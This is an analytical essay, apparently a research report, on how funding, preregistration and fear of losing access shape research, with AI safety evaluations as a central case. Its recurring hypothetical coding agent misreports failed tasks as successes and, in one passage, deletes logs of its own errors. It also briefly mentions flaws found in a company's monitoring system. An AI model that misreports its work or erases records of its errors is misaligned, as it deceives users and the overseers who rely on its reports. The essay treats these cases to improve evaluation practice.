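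Across her whole sample, a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective in trials involving its maker than in trials against the same competitors without the maker's involvement. Differences in dose, trial length and patients explained almost none of this gap. Unpublished trials explained between about half and nine-tenths of it, depending on how many she assumed to exist.

The gap shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require registration before the first patient enrolled. It was also smaller among registered trials than among unregistered ones, though this evidence is weaker. Oostrom warns that there were other changes too, including a 2007 law on reporting results. Still, her findings give good reason to think that registration reduces the bias sponsors introduce by leaving results out.

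### Registered reports in psychology

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. Ninety-six per cent of the ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44 per cent of the registered reports.

A success rate of 96 per cent is hard to believe in any field that tests uncertain ideas, so the ordinary papers probably left out many failures. But the format may not account for the whole gap of 52 percentage points, because psychologists chose which format to use. Those who doubted a famous finding may have preferred a registered report because a journal would then publish their failure to repeat it. Scheel and colleagues conclude only that less publication bias and fewer false positives plausibly explain part of the gap.

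### Registration without a detailed plan

Economists often register a trial without saying how they will analyse it. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) used this to study registration separately from analysis plans. They collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles about randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Researchers had registered 83 of the trials before they ended, and 44 of these registrations included an analysis plan.

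Registration alone seemed to make no difference to the bias towards publishing significant results. Significant results were about 1.7 times as likely to be published as others, whether or not the trial was registered. Among registered trials, the ratio was 1.4 with an analysis plan and 2.1 without one. With a plan, results close to the 5 per cent threshold were also about 10 percentage points less likely to be significant.

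This evidence is useful but weaker than it looks. Trials with plans did not do significantly better on the threshold test than trials with no registration, which is odd if plans prevent p-hacking. Researchers who write careful plans may also be more careful in general. Brodeur and colleagues did not preregister this part of their analysis, which they describe as exploratory.

Many of the registrations were vague, listing "health outcomes", for example, instead of heart attacks. About a third of the estimates in the registered articles were for outcomes that the registration didn't mention. A vague registration lets a sponsor advertise a study as preregistered while leaving nearly every choice open.

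### Switched outcomes and missing results

A detailed plan still achieves little if nobody compares it with the report. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues compared the two for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, and found that 58 of the 67 trials were misreported. Goldacre said in Retraction Watch's *Top journals give mixed response to learning published trials didn’t proceed* (2016) that the reports had left out 301 planned outcomes and silently added 357 new ones.

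The team wrote to the journals about each misreported trial. All five journals endorsed the CONSORT reporting guide, yet they rejected most of the letters, according to The Publication Plan's *Disparities claimed between stance and action on clinical trial outcome reporting* (2019). Some editors replied that plans can turn out to be wrong and that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship", as *COMPare* records. Researchers do sometimes need to change a plan, but CONSORT already allows for that and asks them to declare the change. The count of misreported trials includes those with innocent changes, so it doesn't show how often researchers switched outcomes to get a better result.

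American law goes further than the journals by requiring results as well as registration. According to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), sponsors of many drug and device trials must post their results within a year of finishing data collection on the main outcome. This applies even if the results are negative or the product never reaches the market.

Many sponsors ignore the requirement to report results. Pharmacally's *FDA Shines a Floodlight on Hidden Trial Data* (2026) reports that an internal analysis by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found no results for 29.6 per cent of the trials very likely to be covered. On 30 March 2026 the FDA (2026) sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials.

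The FDA can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* reports 232 preliminary warnings and eight formal notices since 2013, but no fines. Even a year of maximum fines would total $3.65 million, about a tenth of the $35 million that Oostrom gives as the average cost of a late-stage trial. A company that expects a bad result to hurt sales could easily decide to pay the fines rather than publish it.

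### The PREP-Eval protocol

AI evaluators have no such law, but they do have a proposed procedure. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, divide an evaluation into six phases and put registration at the end of the third. Applied to the invented coding study, it might work like this:

| Phase | What evaluators do | In the coding study |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals | State the purpose, the system and what would count as an answer | Find out how often the agent reports success on a task it failed |
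| 2. Design | Choose and justify the methods and the analysis | Use 500 hard tasks and count "essentially complete" as a claim of success |
| 3. Plan | Write a plan, invite comments and register it with a date | File the plan before running the agent |
| 4. Data collection | Run a pilot, record any changes, then run the full test | Try 20 spare tasks, fix a scoring error, then run the 500 |
| 5. Analysis | Explore the data, then carry out the planned analysis and check it | Calculate the rate of hidden failures as planned |
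| 6. Conclusions | Report the results and explain every departure from the plan | Explain why three tasks had to be left out |

Evaluators can make the plan public or show it only to a review board or another trusted body. Carro and colleagues favour inviting comments on the plan because this discourages people from registering a study after they have run it. Someone who has already finished a study can't easily change its design at a reviewer's request.

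The protocol is weak in its fifth phase, where evaluators may adjust the analysis plan after a first look at the data. A company could press for a convenient change then, and readers would depend on the evaluators to report it in the sixth phase. An evaluator that takes company money should probably commit to its main analysis before anyone sees the data, and label any other analysis as exploratory.

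Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol does not suit purely exploratory work or evaluations on very short timelines, which could include a hurried test before a model's release. They illustrate it with one hypothetical study and five existing ones, to which they applied it retrospectively. These examples show how to fill in the protocol but not whether it changes what evaluators report.

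### Preregistered AI studies so far

The UK AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it uses preregistration, partly to speed up its evaluations, according to Carro and colleagues. They also note that RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) recommends it as a gold standard. But few published safety evaluations of the leading companies' models seem to come with a public plan.

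Researchers in neighbouring areas have gone further, with mixed results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, has a registered protocol and lists departures from it. It states that the registration preceded the public manuscript, which is a weaker assurance than registering before collecting data. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) records 147 amendments to its plan and keeps every negative result. That is admirably open, but few readers will check them all, and a plan that changes so often doesn't constrain researchers much.

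*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) tested whether machine-learning researchers could use preregistration. Six PhD students applied a protocol to a problem of predicting depression in teenagers, and five saw clear value in the protocol. The trial was too small to show whether it made their results more accurate.

### Cheap experiments, exploration and changing models

Cheating with preregistration is much easier in AI than in medicine. A drug company can't secretly recruit thousands of patients, see the result and then register the trial, but an AI company can run a test in an afternoon, as often as it likes. *Preregister Experiments with AI Agents* warns that low costs combined with many free choices create a high risk of searching for a result. If a company tries 20 wordings of a prompt, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least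 one false positive is 64 per cent. The company could then register only the successful wording and run it again on the same tasks.

Researchers can avoid the suspicion that they tuned a study to the model it tests by registering the study and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. This works well for outsiders, who had no way to use the model before they registered, but not for the developer, which may have had it for months.

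Exploratory work poses a more basic problem for preregistration. Nobody could have listed in advance the vulnerabilities that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring system. An evaluator can still register which systems it will attack, how long it will attack them, and that it intends to report every serious flaw. It can also separate exploration from testing. Suppose the institute tries 100 tasks and notices that the agent hides failures mainly on long ones. It could then register that hypothesis and test it on 400 new tasks.

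Models may also change during a study. Suppose the agent hides failures on 50 of the first 200 tasks, the company updates it, and the new version hides failures on 15 of the remaining 300. The combined rate is 13 per cent, which describes neither the old version (25 per cent) nor the new one (5 per cent). The plan should therefore specify the exact version and what happens after an update, and the contract should require the company to keep the old version available. In *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes personalised content, the researchers instead limited in advance how many changes they could make to the system and recorded every failed attempt.

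### Sealed plans

A public plan could let a company prepare for the test. If the institute publishes its 500 tasks in March and runs them in May, the company has two months to train the agent on them. The agent might then report its failures on those tasks but continue to hide its failures on others.

The institute could instead commit to a plan without publishing it right away. Registries such as the Open Science Framework can store a dated plan and keep it private for a time, as *Pre-registration and Registered Reports* explains. The institute could also publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code calculated from its text. Changing a single comma produces a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. When the institute releases the plan, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text is the original. Manifund's *PRML* describes a small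 project that aims to make commitments of this kind for AI evaluations and has begun to discuss a first pilot.

The institute could seal eight different plans and open only the one that worked. To prevent this, it should number its plans in a public log and open all of them by a stated date. A trusted outsider should also read each plan before the test, since the public can't comment on a sealed plan.

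The tasks stay secret only until the institute uses them. If the agent runs on the company's computers, the company can record every task, so the institute needs new ones for its next study. *Aegix Pulse* similarly ruled out reusing a test set once its researchers had seen it.

### Biased questions and comparisons

A sponsor can preregister a biased study and follow the plan exactly. The coding company could register a test that uses only easy tasks, count every ambiguous case against itself, and still truthfully report a low rate of hidden failures. Oostrom found that drug companies tend to test their products against weaker competitors, and a registry would record that choice without correcting it.

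Reviewers of a registered report have more power, because they can demand hard tasks or a fairer comparison before the study starts. But they can improve only the proposals that reach them. In the coding study, no reviewer would see the institute's original proposal, because nobody paid for the work. Preregistration also didn't settle who controlled the questions in Meta's studies of the 2020 American election.

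## Why safeguards leave the choice of questions to funders

A funder that chooses the right question, method or researcher can get a useful result without interfering in the study. Suppose the company behind the coding agent pays the institute to find out whether the agent works faster than human programmers. The institute preregisters the study, follows its plan and publishes without asking permission. The agent turns out to be faster, and the company can truthfully advertise the result as independent research, even though nobody has measured how often the agent hides its failures.

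The company could also fund the study of hidden failures and still get a mild answer by hiring researchers who sincerely think "essentially complete" is too vague to count as a claim of success.

### How funding can favour a method

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, call this process industrial selection and illustrate it with a medical disaster. In the late 1970s, many cardiologists expected that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks, but they disagreed about how to test this. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which was expensive and took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks.

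Drug companies mostly funded the quicker method. Researchers who used it published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their measure gradually became the default even for researchers without company funding. In 1989, a large trial that counted deaths found that the drugs greatly increased mortality. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

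Morganroth held the same views before and after companies began funding him, and many company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the drugs. Winkle's case looks more like ordinary pressure, because companies cancelled his contracts after he identified a potentially deadly side effect and began testing more rigorously.

Holman and Bruner then built a computer model in which money cannot corrupt anyone. Scientists choose between treatment A, which succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and treatment B, which succeeds 45 per cent of the time. In each round, every scientist runs trials of the treatment she thinks is better. She then updates her belief using her own results and those of colleagues in her network, following Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. But the scientists measure success in different ways, and some of their methods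 make B look better than it is.

The company that sells B funds any scientist whose method overstates B's success rate by more than, say, 3 percentage points. The money pays for extra trials, which give her colleagues more data that favour B. The extra trials also help her method spread. When a scientist leaves, a newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field, with a probability proportional to the number of trials that person runs. If 19 scientists run 75 trials each, the newcomer has about a 5 per cent chance of copying any one of them. If the company pays one of them to run 100 more, the chance that the newcomer copies her rises to more than 11 per cent.

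Even modest funding made the simulated scientists much less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger sums made it less likely still. When all the scientists used the same method, the company had no methods to choose between.

A simplified example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 50 of 100 research groups use a method that favours the sponsor, and the sponsor funds all 50. Each funded group trains two successors, each unfunded group trains one, and successors keep the method they learned. After one round, 100 groups use the favoured method and 50 don't. After five rounds, 1,600 use it and 50 don't, so the method has spread to 97 per cent of the field without anyone changing a finding.

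Independent funding can make the problem worse. Suppose a public agency now rewards the most productive groups, which are the ones with company money, by paying for each to train a third successor. Their share after five rounds rises above 99 per cent. If the agency instead pays for one extra successor at every group, the share is still 88 per cent. In Holman and Bruner's simulations, scientists became less reliable when an agency rewarded productivity, but considerably more reliable when it ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity.

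The model shows that selection can mislead an honest field, but not how often this happens. The scientists in the model never question their methods, whereas real cardiologists eventually ran a trial that counted deaths. Such corrections may be harder in AI safety, which has few measures as unambiguous as death.

### Evidence from health research

Alice Fabbri, Lisa Bero and others reviewed 36 studies of industry's influence on research agendas (University of Sydney, *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed*, 2018). Nineteen showed that companies favour research on things they can sell. Food companies, for example, typically fund work on single nutrients rather than whole diets, which lets them market products containing those nutrients as healthy.

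Another seven studies drew on internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. These companies set research agendas that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits, then promoted the agendas to outsiders through conferences and committees. The remaining ten studies covered researchers' experiences. Industry funding was associated with a shift towards applied, commercial work, and researchers who accepted it tended to be more comfortable with industry's role.

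Fabbri's team also examined projects sponsored by food companies. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, 40 per cent concerned lack of physical activity and only 10 per cent concerned highly processed food. Each project could be sound, yet together they draw attention away from the companies' products. The team found enough detail for only two sponsors, Coca-Cola and a research centre belonging to the chocolate maker Mars, so the figures may not describe the whole industry.

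It is harder to show that company money changes what an entire field studies, because company-funded research might add to other research without displacing any. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some analyses found a bias towards private needs in universities that work with industry, while others found no significant effect. These analyses relied on surveys, interviews and case studies, but researchers may not notice what influences their choice of topic.

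### Meta's studies of the 2020 election

In the best-documented case, Facebook (now Meta) accepted most of the usual safeguards. In August 2020 it announced a project to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's American election (Facebook, 2020). The company's researchers had approached two professors, Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who then picked 15 other academics.

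None of the academics took money from Meta. Tucker told Fortune (2020) that this was "crucial to our independence". The academics and Meta's researchers preregistered the studies together. Meta could review papers and remove confidential or personal information, but it could not block publication. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) adds that the academics proposed the questions and had the final say over the writing. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons.

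Facebook also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to observe the work and comment on it publicly. He spent more than 500 hours in meetings and held 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and members of the academic team, and others with outside experts and research funders. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but he didn't think other companies and academics should copy the arrangement. He wrote in *Science* that the academics had "independence by permission", and explained why to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

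Meta let the academics switch off existing features or show posts in date order, but not invent features that might reduce political polarisation. They could therefore test whether parts of Facebook did harm, but not whether Facebook could build something better.

The academics also had no access to raw data on individual users. Researchers who work with social media companies often get such data by becoming temporary employees, but these academics had refused to be paid, so they had to check Meta's code and watch its staff run analyses on a shared screen. Refusing payment removed one source of influence but left them more dependent on Meta for data. Academics without other resources could not have afforded to work on those terms.

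One team asked Meta for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data, since another team on the project was working with a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had withheld something or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything.

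Meta also influenced which results came out first. The project planned 17 papers, and Meta's researchers recommended starting with the experiments that changed people's feeds, which they had told Wagner were the least likely to show large effects. This order had an innocent reason, since experiments are quicker to analyse, and the academics agreed to it. Still, Wagner concluded that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers" (quoted in Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). By May 2025 only six of the papers had appeared in journals.

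The first four papers came out in July 2023. In the three experiments, changing people's feeds for three months altered what they saw but did not notably affect their political attitudes. Meta's head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, presented this as more evidence that key features of its platforms do not alone cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought some of Clegg's claims went beyond the papers, and pointed out that no serious researcher thought social media was the only cause. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) described the academics as having "full operational and intellectual independence". This was a fair description of how they reached their conclusions, but they did not have full independence in choosing the questions.

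### Changes to Facebook's algorithm during the experiment

From 24 September to 23 December 2020, one of the experiments compared Facebook's normal feed, which an algorithm ranks, with a feed in date order. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary changes to the algorithm during that time, which the paper on the experiment did not report. Meta made the changes to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and nothing suggests that it wanted to influence the study. But because of them, the experiment did not compare the date-order feed with Facebook's usual one.

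The original paper found that untrustworthy sources made up a 41 per cent smaller share of content in the normal feed than in the date-ordered one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent after the election. If the share in the date-ordered feed is set at 100, the share in the normal feed was 59. Without a 24 per cent cut, it would have been about 78, only 22 per cent smaller than in the date-ordered feed.

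This calculation probably overstates the correction, because the changes affected only part of the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. But readers who took the paper as a description of Facebook's everyday algorithm could easily have given it too much credit.

Thorp and Vinson (2024), editors of *Science*, returned to the studies that September in *Context matters in social media*. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the journal did not think a correction was warranted but worried about how people would cite the paper before the 2024 election. Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about its actions during the study.

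Preregistration could not prevent the problem because it restricted only the researchers' analysis, so the company could still change its product. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows it is being studied could change its algorithm to look better. They want platforms to disclose major changes consistently. An AI company could create the same problem by adding a temporary safeguard to a model while an evaluator tests it.

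Other researchers have since found a way to run such experiments without the platform's permission. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (Tucker and Allen, 2025) discusses a study in which Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension and a language model to reorder people's existing feeds. Making polarising posts more or less visible changed how people felt about the other party. The study answers a question closer to the one Meta had not let its partners ask, though it doesn't refute the Meta studies, which tested different changes.

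### Topics that AI companies neglect

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving how models learn from human feedback, which also makes chatbots more useful to customers. Only two were about systems that are safe by design, one was about deliberately building deceptive models to test safety methods on, and none dealt specifically with the dangers of many AI systems interacting. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep having little incentive to work on the last three topics, so progress on them might depend on other funders.

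They also found no papers on controlling models that may act against their developers, but that count no longer reflects companies' work. By 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were running systems to monitor their own AI agents.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It concluded that companies concentrate on training and testing models before release and neglect what happens once people use them. About 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers dealt with the high-risk uses and harms the study searched for.

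Their counts, which give each institution credit for its share of a paper's authors, can be converted into rates:

| Topic | University papers (per 1,000) | Company papers (per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (14.8) | 9 (5.9) |
| Misinformation | 53 (14.8) | 8 (5.2) |
| Finance | 36 (10.1) | 9 (5.9) |
| Inaccurate answers and coding errors | 28 (7.8) | 24 (15.7) |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 (4.5) | 6 (3.9) |
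| Disclosure, audits and standards | 15 (4.2) | 7 (4.6) |

Relative to their output, companies wrote about misinformation roughly a third as often as universities did, but about inaccurate answers twice as often. This fits the idea that companies study flaws that reduce a product's usefulness more readily than harms to other people. But companies and universities wrote about persuasion and audits at nearly the same rates, so commercial incentives can't explain the whole pattern. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from either group on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

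These figures are rough. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords, which would miss relevant papers that used other words, and neither team could count research that companies did not publish. Both teams also counted only what companies' own staff publish, which leaves out research that companies pay outsiders to do.

University researchers neglect many of the same topics, and Strauss and colleagues blame this partly on limited access to data. Only the companies have full records of how people use their models, so an outsider with money and a good question may still lack the data to answer it. Companies also have more influence over the field than universities do, with their papers averaging 78 citations each, against 22 for the universities' papers.

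### Whether funders know which questions matter

Funders may be good at choosing questions. An AI company's engineers know about faults that outsiders don't, and a foundation that follows the whole field can see when groups are duplicating one another's work. Researchers left to themselves may prefer topics that are easy to publish. Experts also disagree about what the field neglects. Strauss and colleagues think that concern about existential risk has drawn attention away from present harms, while Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out research on systems already in use.

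This is a good reason to let funders suggest questions, but not to let them rule questions out. The company that knows most about a fault may also be harmed most if the public hears of it. Its choice of topics needs the most scrutiny when it would be better off if nobody knew the answer. For example, the coding company would be glad to learn why its agent is slow, but it might prefer that nobody counted hidden failures.

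### Open calls, researchers' own topics and funders with different aims

In an open call, any qualified researcher can propose a study, and a pooled fund can run the competition so that no company picks the winners. The wording of the call and the choice of reviewers still affect which studies get funded. A call for work on "making agents more reliable" will attract different proposals from one on "how agents mislead their users". After five rounds of the simplified example, a panel of three reviewers drawn at random would have a majority who use the favoured method more than 99 per cent of the time. The fund could reserve some money for rival methods, or require applicants to test their measure against a slower and more reliable one.

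A funder can also support people or institutes and let them choose their own topics, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does with biologists. This protects a researcher who wants to change direction after an awkward finding. It does less to stop funders from influencing what gets studied through their choice of whom to support, because a funder who knows a researcher's views can often predict what she will study and how.

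Several funders with different aims offer better protection, because one may support a question that another avoids. A consumer group or an insurer, for example, might pay for a comparison of how often different companies' agents hide failures, even if every AI company declined to. Delaney and colleagues suggest that other funders make different "bets" from the companies.

Bero recommends more independent funding, but the simulations suggest that this money could entrench the companies' preferred methods if it is awarded only on past success. Holman and Bruner propose ignoring company-funded work when judging applicants. They concede that this would be unpopular, and their evidence for it comes only from a model. A milder version would judge applicants on a few of their best papers, so that a company grant that merely paid for more papers would help them less.

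Bero also wants researchers to disclose how industry helped shape the question. An AI safety institute could easily do this by stating in each report who proposed the study, what the funder changed and which proposals the funder turned down. Readers of the study on the agent's speed would then learn that the institute had first offered to count hidden failures.

None of these remedies gives researchers data that a company refuses to share. Strauss and colleagues propose graded access to records of how people use AI systems. Academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would get more, and regulators would have the right to demand the rest. Without such access, outsiders are mostly limited to testing released models, much as Piccardi and colleagues tested social media feeds.

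## Self-censorship by researchers who fear losing money or access

A researcher who depends on a company for money, data or unreleased models may practise anticipatory self-censorship, avoiding a topic or softening a finding because the company might object, even though nobody has asked them to.

Suppose the institute finishes its study of the coding agent and reports the rate of hidden failures as planned. One of its researchers also noticed that the agent had twice deleted a log of its own errors, but the director leaves this out of the draft because she expects the company to dislike it. Nobody has broken a rule, since the company hasn't vetoed anything, nobody has crossed the firewall, and the preregistered plan doesn't mention logs. The company may never learn about the omitted finding.

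### What one finding can cost

The company's grant is worth $2 million a year, half of the institute's budget. The director thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the company will end the grant if the report leaves out the logs, and a 15 per cent chance if it mentions them. Mentioning them therefore costs the institute an expected $100,000 a year. The company might also stop giving the institute early access to new models, and the researcher who noticed the logs might be hoping for a job at the company.

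In general, a researcher who considers only her own interests will publish a finding if

*v* > *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + *p*₃*L*₃

Here *v* is the value of the finding to her, and the three *L*s are how much it would hurt her to lose the grant, the access and the future job. Each *p* is how much publishing raises the chance of the corresponding loss. The finding is often worth little to her because most of the benefit goes to people who use the agent, while the losses fall on her and her colleagues.

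A right to publish stops the company from blocking the paragraph about the logs, but it doesn't remove the researcher's reason to leave that paragraph out, because the company can still end the grant, refuse access or hire someone else. A veto at least leaves evidence, as when Boots had to rely on a written clause to stop Betty Dong's thyroid paper and a newspaper could later expose it.

Researchers who care only about safety can decide to withhold findings, just as selfish ones can. An evaluator might think she has a 30 per cent chance of finding a serious fault next year if the company lets her back in. If publishing a minor finding now makes her return 5 percentage points less likely, it lowers her chance of finding the serious fault by 1.5 points. She could sincerely decide that publishing isn't worth it. But reporting a serious fault would put her access at much greater risk. Her access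 is useful to the public only if she is willing to lose it to report such a fault, and years of withholding minor findings would prepare her poorly for that.

Self-censorship depends on what a researcher expects the company to do. She may fear losing a grant that the company would have happily renewed, so her self-censorship doesn't show that the company meant any harm.

### What American scientists stopped doing

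For *Forbidden Knowledge* (2005), Joanna Kempner, Clifford Perlis and Jon Merz interviewed 41 researchers at leading American universities, in fields from genetics to sociology. Nearly half felt constrained by formal rules, but informal constraints, such as fear of hostile colleagues or activists, affected them even more. Some avoided experiments on certain animals because of animal rights campaigners. The sample was too small to show how common this is.

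In *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) studied scientists who had been through the same controversy. In July 2003 a congressman tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour, and lost by two votes. That October a congressional staff member mistakenly sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had compiled the list. The NIH reviewed the grants, defended all of them and withdrew no money.

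Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers two to three years later and then surveyed all 162 people involved, of whom 82 replied. Fifty-one per cent said they now removed potentially controversial words from their NIH applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Another 7 per cent had reframed studies to make them less sensitive, for example by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people with minority sexual preferences. Seventeen per cent had dropped studies or decided not to renew them. Four people had changed careers, including one who left the country and one who gave up academic research.

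Most respondents (71 per cent) agreed that the controversy had created a chilling effect, but only 34 per cent thought it had made them less likely to get NIH money. The interviews suggest that these figures differ because many researchers were censoring themselves and expected this to protect their funding. Even those who were proud to be on the list, and said it had strengthened their commitment to the work, censored themselves to some extent.

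These are people's own accounts of why they did something years earlier. A scientist who dropped a failing study might blame Congress, and Kempner says her study can't establish cause. The people who replied may also not have been typical. Three people declined to take part because they feared that someone might subpoena the data, while eight were openly enthusiastic. But even if none of the people who didn't reply had dropped a study, about 9 per cent of all those involved would still have dropped one. Kempner couldn't check the answers against the NIH's public database of grants, because researchers had removed the words she would have searched for.

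Unlike AI evaluators, these scientists were threatened by politicians and defended by their funder. This makes the result more worrying, since they censored themselves anyway. However, they changed their topics and applications, and the study doesn't show that anyone softened a result.

Kempner also points out that all researchers adjust their proposals to suit funders, and she counted only changes that people attributed to the controversy. Self-censorship in AI safety would be just as hard to separate from ordinary fundraising. An institute that drops a proposal because the funder prefers another topic may simply be responding to the funder's stated priorities.

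### Evidence from AI evaluators and companies

In Bak-Coleman's invented example, an evaluator worries that the company won't invite him back unless his report is glowing. The worry is plausible, because AI companies decide who gets access and don't need a reason to pick someone else next time. But the example isn't evidence that a real evaluator has softened a report.

Researchers who have no contract with a company can also lose access. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven major developers and found that none offered outside researchers comprehensive protection. The companies' terms of service often prohibited safety tests, such as attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and companies could suspend the accounts of people who ran them. A researcher who needs her account for future work therefore has a reason to avoid tests that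 could get it suspended.

Under the confidentiality policy METR described in February 2026, staff may comment on AI companies using only public information. They may make specific points, such as that a company's safety framework lacks something METR recommends. They should avoid blanket statements, such as that no company is close to being able to do a certain task, "except in official communication". New staff practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews.

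These rules are meant to stop staff from revealing what METR has seen in an unreleased model, which a confident remark about what models can do might give away. But they also make self-censorship harder to spot, since a METR employee who says nothing about a company may just be following the policy. The policy even warns staff that confirming METR doesn't have access to something can reveal information, so an outsider who asks an employee whether a company has shut METR out might get no answer. METR does criticise companies officially, as when it suggested that Anthropic should have described its research speed-up as "roughly two", but outsiders can't tell what it decided to leave out.

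WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Four people familiar with the matter told the magazine that this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. One of those who left, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous. If managers discouraged particular papers, that was pressure from above rather than self-censorship, but it would also have taught the remaining economists which topics to avoid. WIRED relied heavily on unnamed sources, so this evidence is suggestive rather than strong.

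### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press story on ABC News, 2026). It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It has not published the details, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

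The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her concerned an executive's email account. The open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, the letter says, she reported it within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

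Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing secrets or its former employees' private matters, and the researchers have an interest in defending their reputations. Both accounts could also be partly true, if the rules were unclear and the three broke them.

The dismissals could have a chilling effect regardless of who is right about them. Korbak and colleagues write that they have made former colleagues "afraid to speak", and that staff can't tell what is allowed if conduct that was normal a month earlier can now get them fired. An engineer who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure that she isn't doing it too. Her safest response is to tell outside evaluators less, even if OpenAI wants her to keep talking to them, and the evaluators wouldn't know why they were learning less.

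This is a reasonable prediction, but the evidence that it has happened comes from three people who no longer work at OpenAI. Nobody has published a survey of those who remain. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to narrow evaluators' access. OpenAI didn't end that work and chose METR for its embedded programme the following month, but critics found the programme's access much narrower than Sam Altman had promised.

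OpenAI could reduce the fear without revealing anything about the three cases. The letter asks the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. If OpenAI gave staff written examples of what they may share, and named someone who can approve doubtful cases quickly, they could talk to METR without guessing what is allowed.

### How far the remedies go

Long grants paid in advance reduce the fear of losing money. An institute that publishes one report a year faces a renewal decision soon after every report if its grants last one year, but only after every fifth report if they last five. Two of the scientists in Kempner's survey moved to research jobs with guaranteed salaries after the controversy, which suggests that they saw secure pay as a solution, though it does not protect researchers from losing access.

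The AI Evaluator Forum's proposed terms would protect evaluators from retaliatory lawsuits, which are easy to recognise. Retaliation is much harder to prove when a company simply doesn't invite an evaluator back, because the company could say that it wanted different expertise or lacked space. A contract could help by guaranteeing a fixed number of visits and requiring the company to justify ending them early to an outside arbitrator.

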